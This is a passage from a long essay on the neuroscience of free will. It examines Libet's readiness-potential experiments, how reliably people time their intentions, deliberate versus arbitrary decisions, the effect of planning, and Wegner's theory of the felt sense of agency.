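Libet's argument that actions start unconsciously therefore loses its first premise, that the brain decides early. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What is the readiness potential?*, go further and question whether it makes sense to compare the "onset" of the RP with the timing of anything else. If the onset is largely a product of averaging, it need not correspond to any event in the brain, and the gap of a third of a second between the RP and W has no clear meaning.

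The argument's failure does not show that conscious decisions start movements. Crossing the threshold is a brain event that might happen without the person's awareness and cause both the movement and the feeling of having decided to move. At most, the participant's conscious decision to take part determines that she will press, with the exact moment set by a random fluctuation.

Hard determinism is compatible with the brain deciding either a second or a tenth of a second before a movement. The crossing has causes in either case, namely the instructions, the participant's willingness to follow them, and the state of her brain an instant earlier. The noise in the model does not refute determinism any more than the noise in ion channels does, and Bogler and colleagues think it may be very hard to test experimentally whether the noise is truly random. The simulations can't show this either, because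 a computer program generates their random numbers by a fixed rule. The model therefore fits the RP just as well when earlier states completely determine its noise.

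## Can people tell when they decided?

Libet compared the start of the readiness potential (RP) with W, the time at which people reported feeling the urge to move. The start of the RP turned out to be a poor sign of a decision, and W also has problems. Libet took W, after a small correction, as the moment when a conscious intention appears. If people are badly wrong about that moment, his results cannot show that consciousness comes late.

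### Reading a moving clock

In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because his timings of stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match those of the Astronomer Royal. The Prussian astronomer Friedrich Bessel later argued that every observer has his own constant error, regardless of training. Han, Steinborn and Cao retell the story in *Decoding time from space* (2026) because the astronomers' method inspired the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt's clock, which Libet later adapted.

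People make sizeable errors with this clock even when they only have to time a sound. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, participants' average errors ranged from 40 milliseconds (ms) too early to 33 ms too late, and each person's answers typically varied by about 111 ms from trial to trial. Average errors also differ between studies, from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late. People tend to remember a moving object as slightly further along than it was, and their answers depend on which part of the dial they attend to. When the hand turns faster, they report their urges closer to the keypress. A keypress can last more than 200 ms, so people who try to time its start give earlier answers than people who try to time its end.

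Libet corrected W by the average error participants made when timing a pulse on the hand. As Han and colleagues point out, this correction works only if people become aware of an urge as quickly as they become aware of a touch. In Miller's experiment, 10 to 15% of the reported decision times were later than the keypress the decision was supposed to produce.

Most of these errors are still smaller than Libet's gap of a third of a second. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard made this point in *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity* (Haggard and Libet, 2001), a published exchange between the two men, noting that dividing attention between a clock and something else shifts people's timing by at most 70 ms. In 2021 the psychologist Moritz Braun and colleagues pooled almost 40 experiments like Libet's. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023)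 reports that the average gap between the start of the brain activity and W was 479 ms, though only six published studies had measured it. Misreading the clock therefore probably doesn't explain why W comes after the RP begins. A more serious problem is that W partly depends on things that happen after the movement.

### Events after the movement change W

Banks and Isham (2009) had people press a button that they could not feel move. A beep signaled each press, but the experimenters delayed it by 5 to 60 ms. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on a video delayed by 120 ms, and the reported time of their decision moved 44 ms later. A beep that has not sounded yet cannot delay an intention, so people must have worked out when they decided partly from when they thought they had moved.

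Participants may not have worked it out entirely in this way, since W moved by only about a third of the video delay. But they could feel their hand moving, so the video may not have shifted their sense of when they moved by the full 120 ms. In 2007, Hakwan Lau and colleagues found a smaller effect when they applied magnetic pulses to a region at the front of the brain that helps prepare movements. A pulse 200 ms after the movement began made W 16 ms earlier, but pulses half a second or more after it made no difference.

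Haggard and Cole (2007) found a result that seems to conflict with this. When a press caused a tone, the tone did not shift W if participants knew beforehand that they would have to report their intention. The press was not hidden from them, so they had less need to rely on the tone. But when participants learned only afterwards whether to report the intention, the press or the tone, they gave roughly the same time for all three. They apparently had no separate memory of when the intention came unless they were watching for it.

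W also varies with the procedure and the person. Dominik and colleagues repeated Libet's whole experiment in 2018 and obtained a W 105 ms later than his. Their participants placed the pulse on the hand 193 ms later than Libet's had, perhaps because they had not practised timing it. In other experiments, W depended on whether people had already done a series in which they timed the movement itself. Easily hypnotised people put their intention about 20 ms after the movement on average, while people who practised mindfulness meditation put it about 150 ms before. Triggiani and colleagues ask whether such people form their intentions at different times or only differ in how well they can report them, and the clock cannot distinguish these possibilities.

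Participants may also disagree about what to report. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* suggests that they report when they finally made up their minds rather than when they began to consider moving. If so, W could be a fairly accurate time for the final decision, and the brain activity before it could still include conscious thought.

### Does W follow any part of the brain's preparation?

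If the RP causes the conscious intention, trials with an early RP should also have an early W. Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999. Eight participants pressed a key with their left or right index finger, and in some sessions they freely chose which one to use. The early part of the RP is about equally strong on both sides of the head. Later it becomes stronger on the side opposite the hand about to move, and researchers call this difference the lateralised readiness potential (LRP). The brain must have selected a hand by the time the LRP appears.

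Both signals appear only when many trials are averaged, so Haggard and Eimer split each person's trials into an early-W half and a late-W half and averaged each separately.

| Trials | W before the movement | Start of LRP before the movement | Time from LRP to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early W | 530 ms | 906 ms | 376 ms |
| Late W | 179 ms | 713 ms | 534 ms |

When W was earlier, the LRP also began earlier, but the RP did not and, if anything, began later. Haggard and Eimer concluded that the LRP could be the cause of the conscious intention, but the RP could not. If they are right, people become aware of an intention only once the brain has settled on a particular movement.

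Libet objected that Haggard and Eimer had asked people when they "first began to prepare the movement", which might be earlier than when they first wanted to move. Haggard and Eimer also did not measure the start of the RP directly. They compared its average strength between a second and half a second before the movement, and the difference between the two halves was not statistically significant. Schlegel and colleagues (2013) later repeated the experiment and found no relation between W and the LRP either. As Jake Gavenas, Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz report in *Probing for Intentions* (2025), Schlegel's team and Bredikhin and colleagues (2023) also found that W does not vary with the start of the RP.

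That makes the RP seem an unlikely cause of the intention people report. But an unreliable W would also hide a real connection. If someone misjudges the time of even a sound by about 100 ms from trial to trial, some of her "early" intentions are just misreadings of the clock.

Even if Haggard and Eimer were right about the LRP, it came well before W, so their result did not show that the conscious intention starts the act. Haggard calculated that W would have to be about 500 ms too late for the intention to have come first, and he doubted that people could be so wrong. An error of that size would put the intention before the LRP in the trials with an early W and just after it in the others.

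### Interrupting people before they move

In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett published a method that does not require people to remember a time. Participants moved whenever they liked and sometimes heard a tone. If they were already thinking of moving when it sounded, they had to cancel the movement, and otherwise they ignored it. The cancellations left a gap in the record, where few movements followed a tone that came while the person was preparing. The gap began 1.42 seconds before the movement, more than a second before a typical W. The RP began earlier, at 2.17 seconds before the movement.

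Matsuhashi and Hallett proposed that people become aware of an intention in two stages. At first they can report it only if something draws their attention to it, and later they notice it without a prompt. If this is right, Libet's clock measures when people reach the second stage.

*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* compared the two methods in the same 12 people. The tone method dated the start of their intentions to around when the RP began, on average 2 seconds earlier than the clock method did. This difference is several times larger than the gap on which Libet based his argument. Depending on the method, one could conclude that the same person becomes conscious of her intention long after the RP begins or at about the same time.

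The early dates are also open to doubt, because they are correct only if people can judge at once whether they are preparing to move, and if judging does not disturb the preparation. Gavenas and colleagues point out that if the judgement takes 300 ms, the method dates every intention 300 ms too early. That would account for only a small part of a 2-second difference, but a tone might also interrupt people who were merely ready to move and make them think they had been about to move. Ceci Verbaarschot and colleagues addressed such concerns in a 2019 study also called *Probing for Intentions*. Its participants cancelled movements from about 1.4 to 0.65 seconds ahead.

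### Is there an RP when people say they were preparing?

Elisabeth Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG while participants watched a stream of black letters and pressed a key whenever they liked. When an orange letter appeared, participants were to press at once if they had already been preparing to, and otherwise do nothing. The voltage showed an RP-like build-up before the orange letter only when participants then reported, by pressing, that they had been preparing. In 2020 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had a computer interrupt people either when it detected an RP or when it detected none. People were more likely to say they had been preparing when the computer had detected an RP. Both results suggest that people have some awareness of the process behind the RP, which would undermine Libet's claim that the process is unconscious.

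Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz suspected that some of the interruptions came too late. If a movement is already under way when the orange letter appears, the person presses the key whether or not she means it as an answer. A readiness potential would precede this press as it does any other, and the experimenters would count the press as a report that she was preparing to move.

In their own experiment, participants waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they wanted. If they heard a tone first, they had to stop, and a second later they answered whether they had been preparing to move. A press within 200 ms of the tone counted as a failure to stop. There were 24 participants, and on average each answered "no" about 33 times and "yes" about 20 times, and failed to stop about 16 times. The researchers analysed the EEG of the 20 who showed a visible RP.

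The voltage before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no". The data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. But before failures to stop, the voltage had built up much as it does before an ordinary movement.

A small example with made-up voltages, in millionths of a volt, shows how the earlier results could have come about:

| Trials | Number | Average voltage before the tone |
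|---|---|---|
| Answered "no" | 33 | −1 |
| Stopped and answered "yes" | 20 | −1 |
| Failed to stop | 16 | −5 |
| "Yes" and failures together | 36 | −2.8 |

The 20 "yes" trials add up to −20 and the 16 failures to −80, so the 36 trials average about −2.8. The mixed group therefore seems to show an RP nearly three times as strong as the "no" group, even though the voltage was the same for both answers when people could still stop. When Gavenas and colleagues mixed their real recordings in this way, an RP-like build-up appeared before "yes".

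They think Schultze-Kraft's result has a similar explanation, because computers can usually detect a coming movement only within about the last 0.6 seconds before it. In 2023 Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had people answer with the hand they were not using for the task, and the link between the readiness potential and the answers disappeared. This makes the criticism of their earlier experiment fairly convincing. However, the 2025 recordings are less clear-cut than the example, because the average voltage before "yes" also did not differ clearly from the voltage before failures to stop.

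The link reappears in Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), *Action fluency and conscious intention*. Fluent typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Tones sometimes interrupted them between words, and they then said whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. The researchers used each typist's usual pauses to estimate when the interrupted word would have begun. Typists became as likely to answer "yes" as "no" about 1.1 seconds before that moment in one experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in another. The margins of error were wide, with a range of 0.4 to 1.8 seconds for the first estimate.

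In the second experiment, which included EEG, an RP-like signal was stronger before "yes" than before "no". There was also modest evidence that the signal had already become one-sided before "yes", as Haggard and Eimer's account would predict. Huang and colleagues excluded interruptions that came too late for typists to stop, so the mixing in the example above is a less likely explanation. But tones that got a "no" came about a third of a second earlier in the pause than tones that got a "yes", and tones in general came only about 0.6 seconds after the previous word. The one second of EEG before a "no" therefore included more of the time spent typing that word, which might by itself make the signals differ.

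The typing task has the advantage of giving people something definite to intend. A typist who answers "yes, *giraffe*" is reporting more than a vague readiness to press a key. That may be why she can report it so early. She may also have thought of the word before forming any intention to type it.

Other evidence suggests that people sometimes have no intention that they could report. In 2013, Logan Schneider and colleagues had a computer predict people's movements from their EEG, and asked them what they were thinking when it predicted one. In about 30% of cases, they were not thinking of moving. Roughly half of these could have been false alarms, which leaves about 15% of all cases in which the brain seemed to be preparing a movement without the person knowing. In some of those, though, the activity might have died away before any movement.

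### Does an intention have a first moment?

All these methods are meant to find when an intention begins, but it may not begin at a single moment. Haggard suggested that an intention may build up over half a second or more, and that people who have to name one moment pick roughly the middle. Similarly, listeners hear a spoken syllable as starting later than it physically does. If Haggard is right, W is later than the start of the intention, even if people read the clock perfectly.

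In some models, an intention does have a beginning. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) describes one based on the accumulator model. The person experiences an intention when the accumulating activity crosses a threshold lower than the one that triggers movement. If the activity then falls back, she drops the intention and does not move.

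Simulations by Gavenas and colleagues suggest otherwise. They tested several combinations of models to see how people could answer sensibly when the RP before the tone gave them no information. When they assumed that answers depend on the process behind the RP, only one combination worked. It combined Schurger's original accumulator model with the assumption that people answer "yes" if the activity happens to rise in the 200 ms or so after the tone. A participant who says she was preparing would then be relying largely on what her brain did after the tone interrupted her, and her intention need not have begun at any moment before it.

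The researchers think people more likely rely on a different signal, a rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movements. The rhythm was weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers, although one of the two statistical tests did not support the difference. Because the difference appeared before the tone, the weakening might mark the start of an intention, or only of a preparation that people can notice when asked.

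*Tuning into the brain* (2025), a new analysis of five earlier experiments by the same team, gives the RP a larger role in people's reports of their intentions. It argues that the RP belongs to the last stages of brain activity before a movement and so gives people useful information about whether they are about to act. In some experiments it might also prompt them to report an intention. W would then come after the RP because people use the RP, among other things, to answer, and W would not tell us when they formed the intention. This is hard to reconcile with Gavenas's finding unless people use the RP only in its final stage, or use it when they watch for an urge but not when a tone interrupts them.

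The typing experiments do not settle whether intentions begin suddenly. The proportion of "yes" answers rises smoothly as the next word approaches, but this curve, like the RP, is an average over many occasions. It would rise smoothly even if each intention appeared in an instant, at a different point in each pause.

People might date an intention more accurately if they formed it as a separate step before acting. Vinding and colleagues (2014) asked participants to decide to press a key, then wait one full turn of the clock, about 2.55 seconds, before pressing it. On average, participants placed the decision 2.558 seconds before the press, very close to the instructed delay. However, the clock hand was back in almost the same place when they pressed, so they could have inferred the time of the decision from its position then.

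People feel that they decide at a particular instant, so an illusionist could say that the lack of a first moment reveals something about the sense of choice. If people reconstruct that instant afterwards, this part of the experience is misleading. But a conscious intention could help start a movement without having a sharp beginning, just as rain can flood a cellar even if nobody can say exactly when the drizzle turned into rain. To show that the intention does nothing, an illusionist would need evidence that the movement would have happened in the same way without it, and the clock and tone experiments can't provide that.

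## Do the findings apply to decisions that people think about?

Libet's result applies to choices in general only if people decide when to flick a wrist much as they make decisions like the student's. Researchers call decisions like hers deliberate, because people make them for reasons and they have consequences, and call decisions like the wrist flick arbitrary. For decades after Libet's experiment, hardly anyone compared the two kinds directly.

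### A thousand dollars for charity

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary decisions in the same people. Participants first rated 50 charitable causes. They then saw the names of two causes at a time and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In deliberate trials, the key they pressed determined which cause would receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each cause would receive $500 whichever key they pressed, and they were told to ignore their preferences. The screen and the movement were the same in both kinds of trial.

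The 18 people whose recordings the researchers analysed did treat the two kinds of choice differently, taking 2.33 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time, against 52% for arbitrary choices, which is close to what guessing would produce. They took longer over deliberate choices, but not arbitrary ones, when they had rated the two causes almost equally.

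The researchers found a clear readiness potential (RP) before arbitrary choices but did not detect one before deliberate choices. In the last second before the press, 14 of the 18 participants showed a significant slope in the voltage before arbitrary choices, and 5 did before deliberate ones. The average slope before deliberate choices was about a seventh as steep as the average slope before arbitrary ones.

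Showing that the RP was absent is harder than showing that it was smaller. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the presence of an RP with how well they fit its absence. A value of 1 favours neither, and values below about a third conventionally count as moderate evidence of absence. When they measured the voltage relative to its level before the names appeared, the values for deliberate choices were 0.47 and 0.97, which is inconclusive. When they instead used the level between a second and half a second before the press, the value fell to 0.332. But a reviewer of Maoz and colleagues' paper pointed out that an RP may build more slowly before a slow decision, in which case the second method would subtract much of it.

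The same reviewer, Redmond O'Connell, suggested another way a real RP could disappear. While people weigh evidence, a positive voltage builds up towards the back of the head, and it might partly cancel the negative RP at the top. However, the slowness of deliberate choices probably does not explain the result. When Maoz and colleagues compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, the average times differed by only 0.23 seconds, and the RP still appeared only before the arbitrary choices.

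Their explanation extends the accumulator model. One pair of accumulators, somewhere in the brain, adds up how much the person values each cause. Another pair, driven largely by noise, lies in the supplementary motor area, beneath the electrode that picks up the RP. In arbitrary trials, the noisy pair triggers the press, so averaging backwards from the press produces an RP. In deliberate trials, the valuing pair triggers the press when the noisy pair is at a random level, so the average shows only a slight slope.

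The values that the researchers fitted to people's choices show what a preference does in this model. Without noise, each accumulator would settle at a level equal to its constant input divided by its leak. An accumulator triggers a press when it reaches 0.3.

| Type of choice | Preferred cause settles at | Other cause settles at | Size of the noise | Choices that agreed with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
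| Deliberate, ratings far apart | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 99% |
| Deliberate, ratings close | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 83% |
| Arbitrary, ratings far apart | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Arbitrary, ratings close | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 49% |

In deliberate trials, only the preferred cause would reach 0.3 without noise. The other wins only when noise pushes it to 0.3 first, which happens more often when the ratings are close. In arbitrary trials, both would reach 0.3 without noise, so noise mostly determines which gets there first. The model therefore fits people's choices well, but it does not test the explanation of the missing RP, because the researchers produced the slight slope by removing the threshold from the noisy pair in deliberate trials.

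An illusionist can also point out that the lateralised readiness potential (LRP), which shows that the brain is preparing one hand rather than the other, was the same before both kinds of choice. In Haggard and Eimer's experiment, the LRP began well before people reported an intention. But nobody asked the participants in the charity experiment when they had decided, so we cannot tell whether they decided before or after the LRP began.

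Maoz and colleagues do not claim that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate decisions than in others. They also expect other brain activity to precede deliberate decisions, since a decision with no preceding brain activity would have to come from outside the brain.

### Conflicting results

Other experiments have not confirmed that the RP disappears when a decision matters. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, tested 50 people, who chose between two options by squeezing a handgrip in their left or right hand. In some trials a good choice earned them money, and in others nothing depended on it. The RP was stronger before the rewarded choices, the opposite of the earlier result. It was about the same whether the rewarded choice was easy or hard, so the amount of thought seemed to make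 no difference. Participants also squeezed harder when there was a reward, which might explain part of the increase, since earlier research had linked greater effort to a larger RP.

Pech and colleagues also describe three experiments that found no significant difference. In one, people played a game either to save a cartoon whale or with no particular goal. In another, participants made moral judgements that they believed either would or would not influence real criminal trials. The third compared a bungee jump into a 192-metre abyss with a one-metre jump, but had only two participants.

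These results make it doubtful that important decisions lack an RP. *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*, a Scientific American essay by researchers who study volition, presents the charity experiment without any contrary evidence. But even if an RP does precede deliberate choices, Libet's argument would still fail, because the early part of an RP does not commit anyone to moving. The deliberate choices in these experiments also took seconds rather than weeks, and nobody has recorded a brain throughout a decision like the student's.

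The essay argues that it hardly matters if trivial acts start unconsciously, because we care about controlling decisions such as whom to marry. That is reasonable if the question is about responsibility. But the essay also describes a survey of more than 600 people, who tended to regard trivial and important choices as equally free. If people feel they consciously start both kinds of act but are wrong about the trivial ones, part of their sense of choice is still an illusion.

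### Free choices and forced ones

An illusionist might expect a free choice to produce much the same brain activity as a forced one. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 49 adults. In free trials, participants saw a balloon with two colours and chose one. In forced trials, the balloon had a single colour, which they had to accept. In both, they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had settled on a colour, and only afterwards indicated which one it was. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

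The researchers looked at the positive voltage towards the back of the head that O'Connell had mentioned. It rose more steeply before fast responses than before slow ones, but reached about the same level just before the press, as we would expect if the brain accumulates evidence up to a fixed threshold. The pattern appeared in both kinds of trial, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two kinds just before the press.

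This similarity supports the illusionist only if a free choice requires its own brain process. The brain could use the same process to commit to a colour whether the screen alone determined the colour or the person's preferences helped determine it. Forced trials also required participants to identify and remember a colour, so they involved a simpler kind of decision.

The experiment casts some doubt on the idea that a missing RP shows that a decision matters. Nothing important depended on the colours, yet after Fong and colleagues processed the recordings to separate neighbouring signals, they saw no typical RP at the top of the head in either kind of trial.

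### Deciding now and deciding for later

The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a more precise version of the objection that Libet's participants had already decided to move when they agreed to take part. He distinguishes proximal intentions, to do something now, from distal intentions, to do something later. The participants' distal intention was conscious, and at most their proximal intentions came late.

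Suppose the student decides on Sunday to apply for medicine and send the form on Friday. On Friday, her brain may begin to prepare the keystroke before she notices an urge to press the key. It would be strange to conclude that an unconscious process chose medicine at that moment. Mele also points out that people do many things intentionally, such as unlocking their own front door, without any conscious intention to do them right then. If so, it is normal for someone carrying out an earlier decision to feel the urge late or not at all. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* similarly defends a freedom that people exercise over time rather than in an instant.

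*The performance of mind* goes further and claims that a consciously guided process gradually recruits the neurons that start the movement. Schleim (2026), in *Free will beyond confusion*, also treats the Libet experiments as tasks of conscious control. He notes that participants had to watch their own mental processes, and that Soon and colleagues found activity in regions associated with conscious processing. This is weak evidence, since the same regions may also be active when people are unaware of what their brains are doing. But it is a fair reason not to call all the activity before W, the reported time of the urge, unconscious.

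Mele's distinction doesn't settle whether consciousness produced the distal decision. The illusionist can say that the student's decision on Sunday also began unconsciously and that her awareness of it had no effect. Experimenters can't time such a decision with a clock, but they can give some people a conscious plan and see whether they behave differently from people without one.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied if-then plans, which take the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". In an experiment he published with Veronika Brandstätter and Angelika Lengfelder in 2001, patients in withdrawal from opiates had until 5 p.m. to write a short CV. That morning, some planned when and where they would write it, while others planned when and where they would have lunch. About eight in ten of the first group finished the CV on time, and none of the second group did. Both groups had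 made plans, so the act of planning alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The groups were small, but Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans in 2006 and found that the plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations.

Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed a wider range of evidence in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (2011). They considered only experiments that randomly assigned people to think about something or not, then measured what they did. In some, people mentally practised a skill, and in others they imagined future events or took another person's point of view. The reviewers concluded that conscious thought has strong effects on behaviour, but that these effects are often indirect and delayed, and depend on unconscious processes.

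Gollwitzer's explanation of if-then plans has the same structure. The person consciously links a situation to an act, and the situation then prompts the act more or less automatically when it arises. A patient who had planned to write his CV after lunch would not need to decide again when he finished eating. Someone measuring his brain activity at that moment might find that the act began unconsciously, but would miss the effect of the plan he had made hours earlier.

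### The plan or its neural basis?

These experiments are good evidence that getting people to plan changes what they do. The illusionist can reply that a plan has a basis in the brain, and that this basis alone causes the action. On this view, the experimenter's question changes the patient's brain, and that change makes him aware of the plan and later leads him to write the CV. His awareness would then reliably accompany the action without causing it.

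Thomas James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, argues that the brain has no separate deciding stage between sensing and acting. His example is a robot that follows walls as if by strategy, although it was built with only simple links between its sensors and its wheels. Nield (2026), in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*, reported the proposal for the news site ScienceAlert and noted that it involved no new experiments or brain scans. That headline goes further than James, who is quoted in Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* as saying that "of course" decisions exist.

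James sets out the original argument, which is mainly philosophical, in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*. He argues that only physical things can cause physical things, and that a decision is not physical. He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which changes when part of the object moves but cannot itself move anything. In his view, neural activity causes both the decision and the action, so the two go together and people mistakenly feel that the decision causes the action. James says he is not dealing with tasks that involve long reasoning, which excludes the student's choice of a degree.

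The argument's weak point is its premise that decisions are not physical. James calls a decision a description of what neurons do. Although a description doesn't move anyone's arm, the neural activity it describes may. He also argues that a university can't cause the police to break up a protest, because it is an abstraction, but that its president, a real person, could. The president would presumably do so by deciding to call them, and that decision would be physical if it was a process in the president's brain.

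James may still be right that no single part of the brain decides. *No Central Executive?* (Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes recent findings which suggest that decisions about what we perceive emerge from activity spread across many brain areas. The brain could still make decisions this way, just as a committee can reach a decision without a chair.

The Scientific American essay answers the worry about the brain by claiming that "we" are our brains, so a choice made by my brain is a choice made by me. But being produced by my brain isn't enough to make something my choice, because my brain also produces my hiccups. The student's decision differs from a hiccup because it responds to her reasons. The essay is still right that she and her brain are not competing causes. If her plan is a pattern of brain activity, then the plan causes whatever that activity causes.

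In a harder version of this reply, the illusionist accepts that the plan has an effect but denies that it matters whether the plan is conscious. The same neural plan might have had the same effect if the patient had never been aware of it. Gollwitzer's experiments cannot rule this out, because they compared patients who had a conscious plan to write the CV with patients who had no such plan, not with patients who had the same plan unconsciously.

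In *Conscious and nonconscious thought*, Shadlen (2026) proposes that thoughts are provisional intentions that often guide behaviour without awareness, and that they become conscious when the brain transforms them into a form that a person could report to others or to herself. If he is right, the student might reach for a cup without a conscious thought, but she could not tell a friend on Sunday that she will apply on Friday, or hold herself to it, unless her plan had this form. Becoming conscious would then change what she could do with the plan. This is a theory rather than an experimental result, and an illusionist could answer that the change of form produces this difference and the experience merely accompanies it. No experiment has yet separated the two, because any change in what people experience is also a change in their brains.

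The illusionist's other reply is that the plan itself has unconscious causes. This is almost certainly true. In the experiments, one cause was the psychologist's request for a plan, and the student did not consciously choose which considerations would occur to her on Sunday. But a plan can cause an act even if something else caused the plan. The experiments on planning depend on this, because the psychologists changed what people did by getting them to plan. If initiation means only that a conscious decision sets an act going, unconscious causes of the decision do not make initiation an illusion. People are mistaken, though, if they also feel that nothing caused the decision.

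## Are the feeling of having acted and the reasons we give worked out afterwards?

When the student sends her application, she feels that her decision made her press the key. Even if it did, she may not have observed the decision causing the action. The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer that their decisions caused their actions, much as they infer that a stone broke a window. If he was right, people could have the feeling when their decision had no effect on what they did, and lack it when their decision had a large effect.

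### Wegner's theory

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), imagine someone looking at a tree on a windless day. She thinks a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, she would begin to feel that she was moving it. She would not feel this if the branch moved before she thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if she saw a lumberjack shaking the tree.

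Wegner and Wheatley argue that people feel they willed an act when a thought about it comes shortly before it (priority), the thought fits the act (consistency), and they notice no other likely cause (exclusivity). The thought need not have caused the act. Unconscious processes might produce both, just as a fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and then brings a storm.

To test the theory, they ran an experiment called "I Spy", in which each of 51 students shared a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a small board on top of the mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects, such as a swan and a car. About every half minute, music in the student's headphones signalled when to stop. The student then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make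 the stop"). The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction. In four trials, the partner forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, and the student heard the object's name half a minute, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

Students felt more strongly that they had intended a forced stop when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before it than when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. Their average rating for forced stops was 52, almost as high as the 56 for stops the partner left to them.

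The evidence from this famous experiment is modest. The partner often failed to force a stop, so the researchers had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students for each timing, and from only eight students for all four. The students were also helping to move the board. Many said they had looked for the objects they heard named, so a student looking for the swan may have gone along willingly when the cursor headed there. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this using the stops that the partner left to the students, and found that students stopped no closer to an object after hearing its name than after hearing the name of something not in the picture. This makes it unlikely that they steered towards the swan, but they could still have resisted less when the partner did. A rating of about 50 for a movement that two people made together also doesn't show that the students firmly believed their own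 thoughts had caused it.

Later experiments avoided some of these problems. In one that Wegner and others published in 2004, the participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while an experimenter behind her reached forward through the sleeves. Participants felt more control over the experimenter's arms when they heard each movement announced beforehand. *Ageing and agency* (2017) used the same idea. Younger adults rated their control over an experimenter's arms at 3.36 on average when the words matched the movements and 1.39 when they did not. The effect was weaker in older adults. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many other experiments with similar results. People can also feel responsible for events they could not have influenced. *Everyday magical powers* (2006) reports that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone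 with a voodoo hex if the experimenters had first led them to think ill of the victim.

There is therefore good evidence that a thought that fits the action and comes at the right time strengthens the feeling of having acted. This evidence is weaker support for Wegner's larger claim that the feeling *consists* of such an inference, because a thought may be only one of several things that affect the feeling.

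### Acting without feeling it

People can also act without feeling that they do. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of someone with a communication disorder at a keyboard. Many helpers believed that the other person was typing, but tests showed that the content of the messages came from the helpers. Wegner and Valerie Fuller produced the same mistake in the laboratory. They asked students to sense a partner's tiny finger movements and answer easy questions for the partner by pressing "yes" or "no". The partner heard none of the questions, yet the students answered 87% of them correctly and gave the partner 37% of the credit.

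In alien hand syndrome, also called anarchic hand, a patient's hand makes purposeful movements that she does not feel she intends. Wegner and Wheatley cite a woman whose left hand groped for nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she had to sleep with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers.

Doctors can produce parts of the experience of acting by stimulating the brain with electricity. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that stimulating the supplementary motor area gave some epilepsy patients an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current at the same place sometimes made that part move. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported stimulating the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move a hand, a foot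 or their lips. With a stronger current they believed they had moved, although their muscles had shown no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved but denied it.

An urge produced by an electrode shows that urges have physical causes, which is a problem only for the view that the will works outside the brain. The patients who thought they had moved are more revealing, because they had no movement to observe and so can't have worked out afterwards from one that they had acted. Their belief seems to have come from activity that normally goes with *preparing* a movement.

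### Comparing prediction with feedback

On a rival account of the feeling, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts the results, including how the movement will feel and look. As the movement happens, the brain compares the prediction with the signals from the eyes, skin and joints. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* explains that people feel more in control when the difference is small. If a light comes on later than a person expected, she feels less sure that she switched it on.

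The best evidence that the brain predicts the results of its own movements comes from touch. In a 1999 experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, participants moved one hand, and a pair of robotic arms passed the movement on as a touch to the other palm. The touch felt stronger when the robots delayed it or changed its direction. This suggests that the brain uses its prediction to dampen sensations it expects, which would also explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. This kind of prediction may go wrong in schizophrenia. Patients who feel that an outside force controls their actions were worse than other patients at correcting their mistakes in a video game when they could not see the results.

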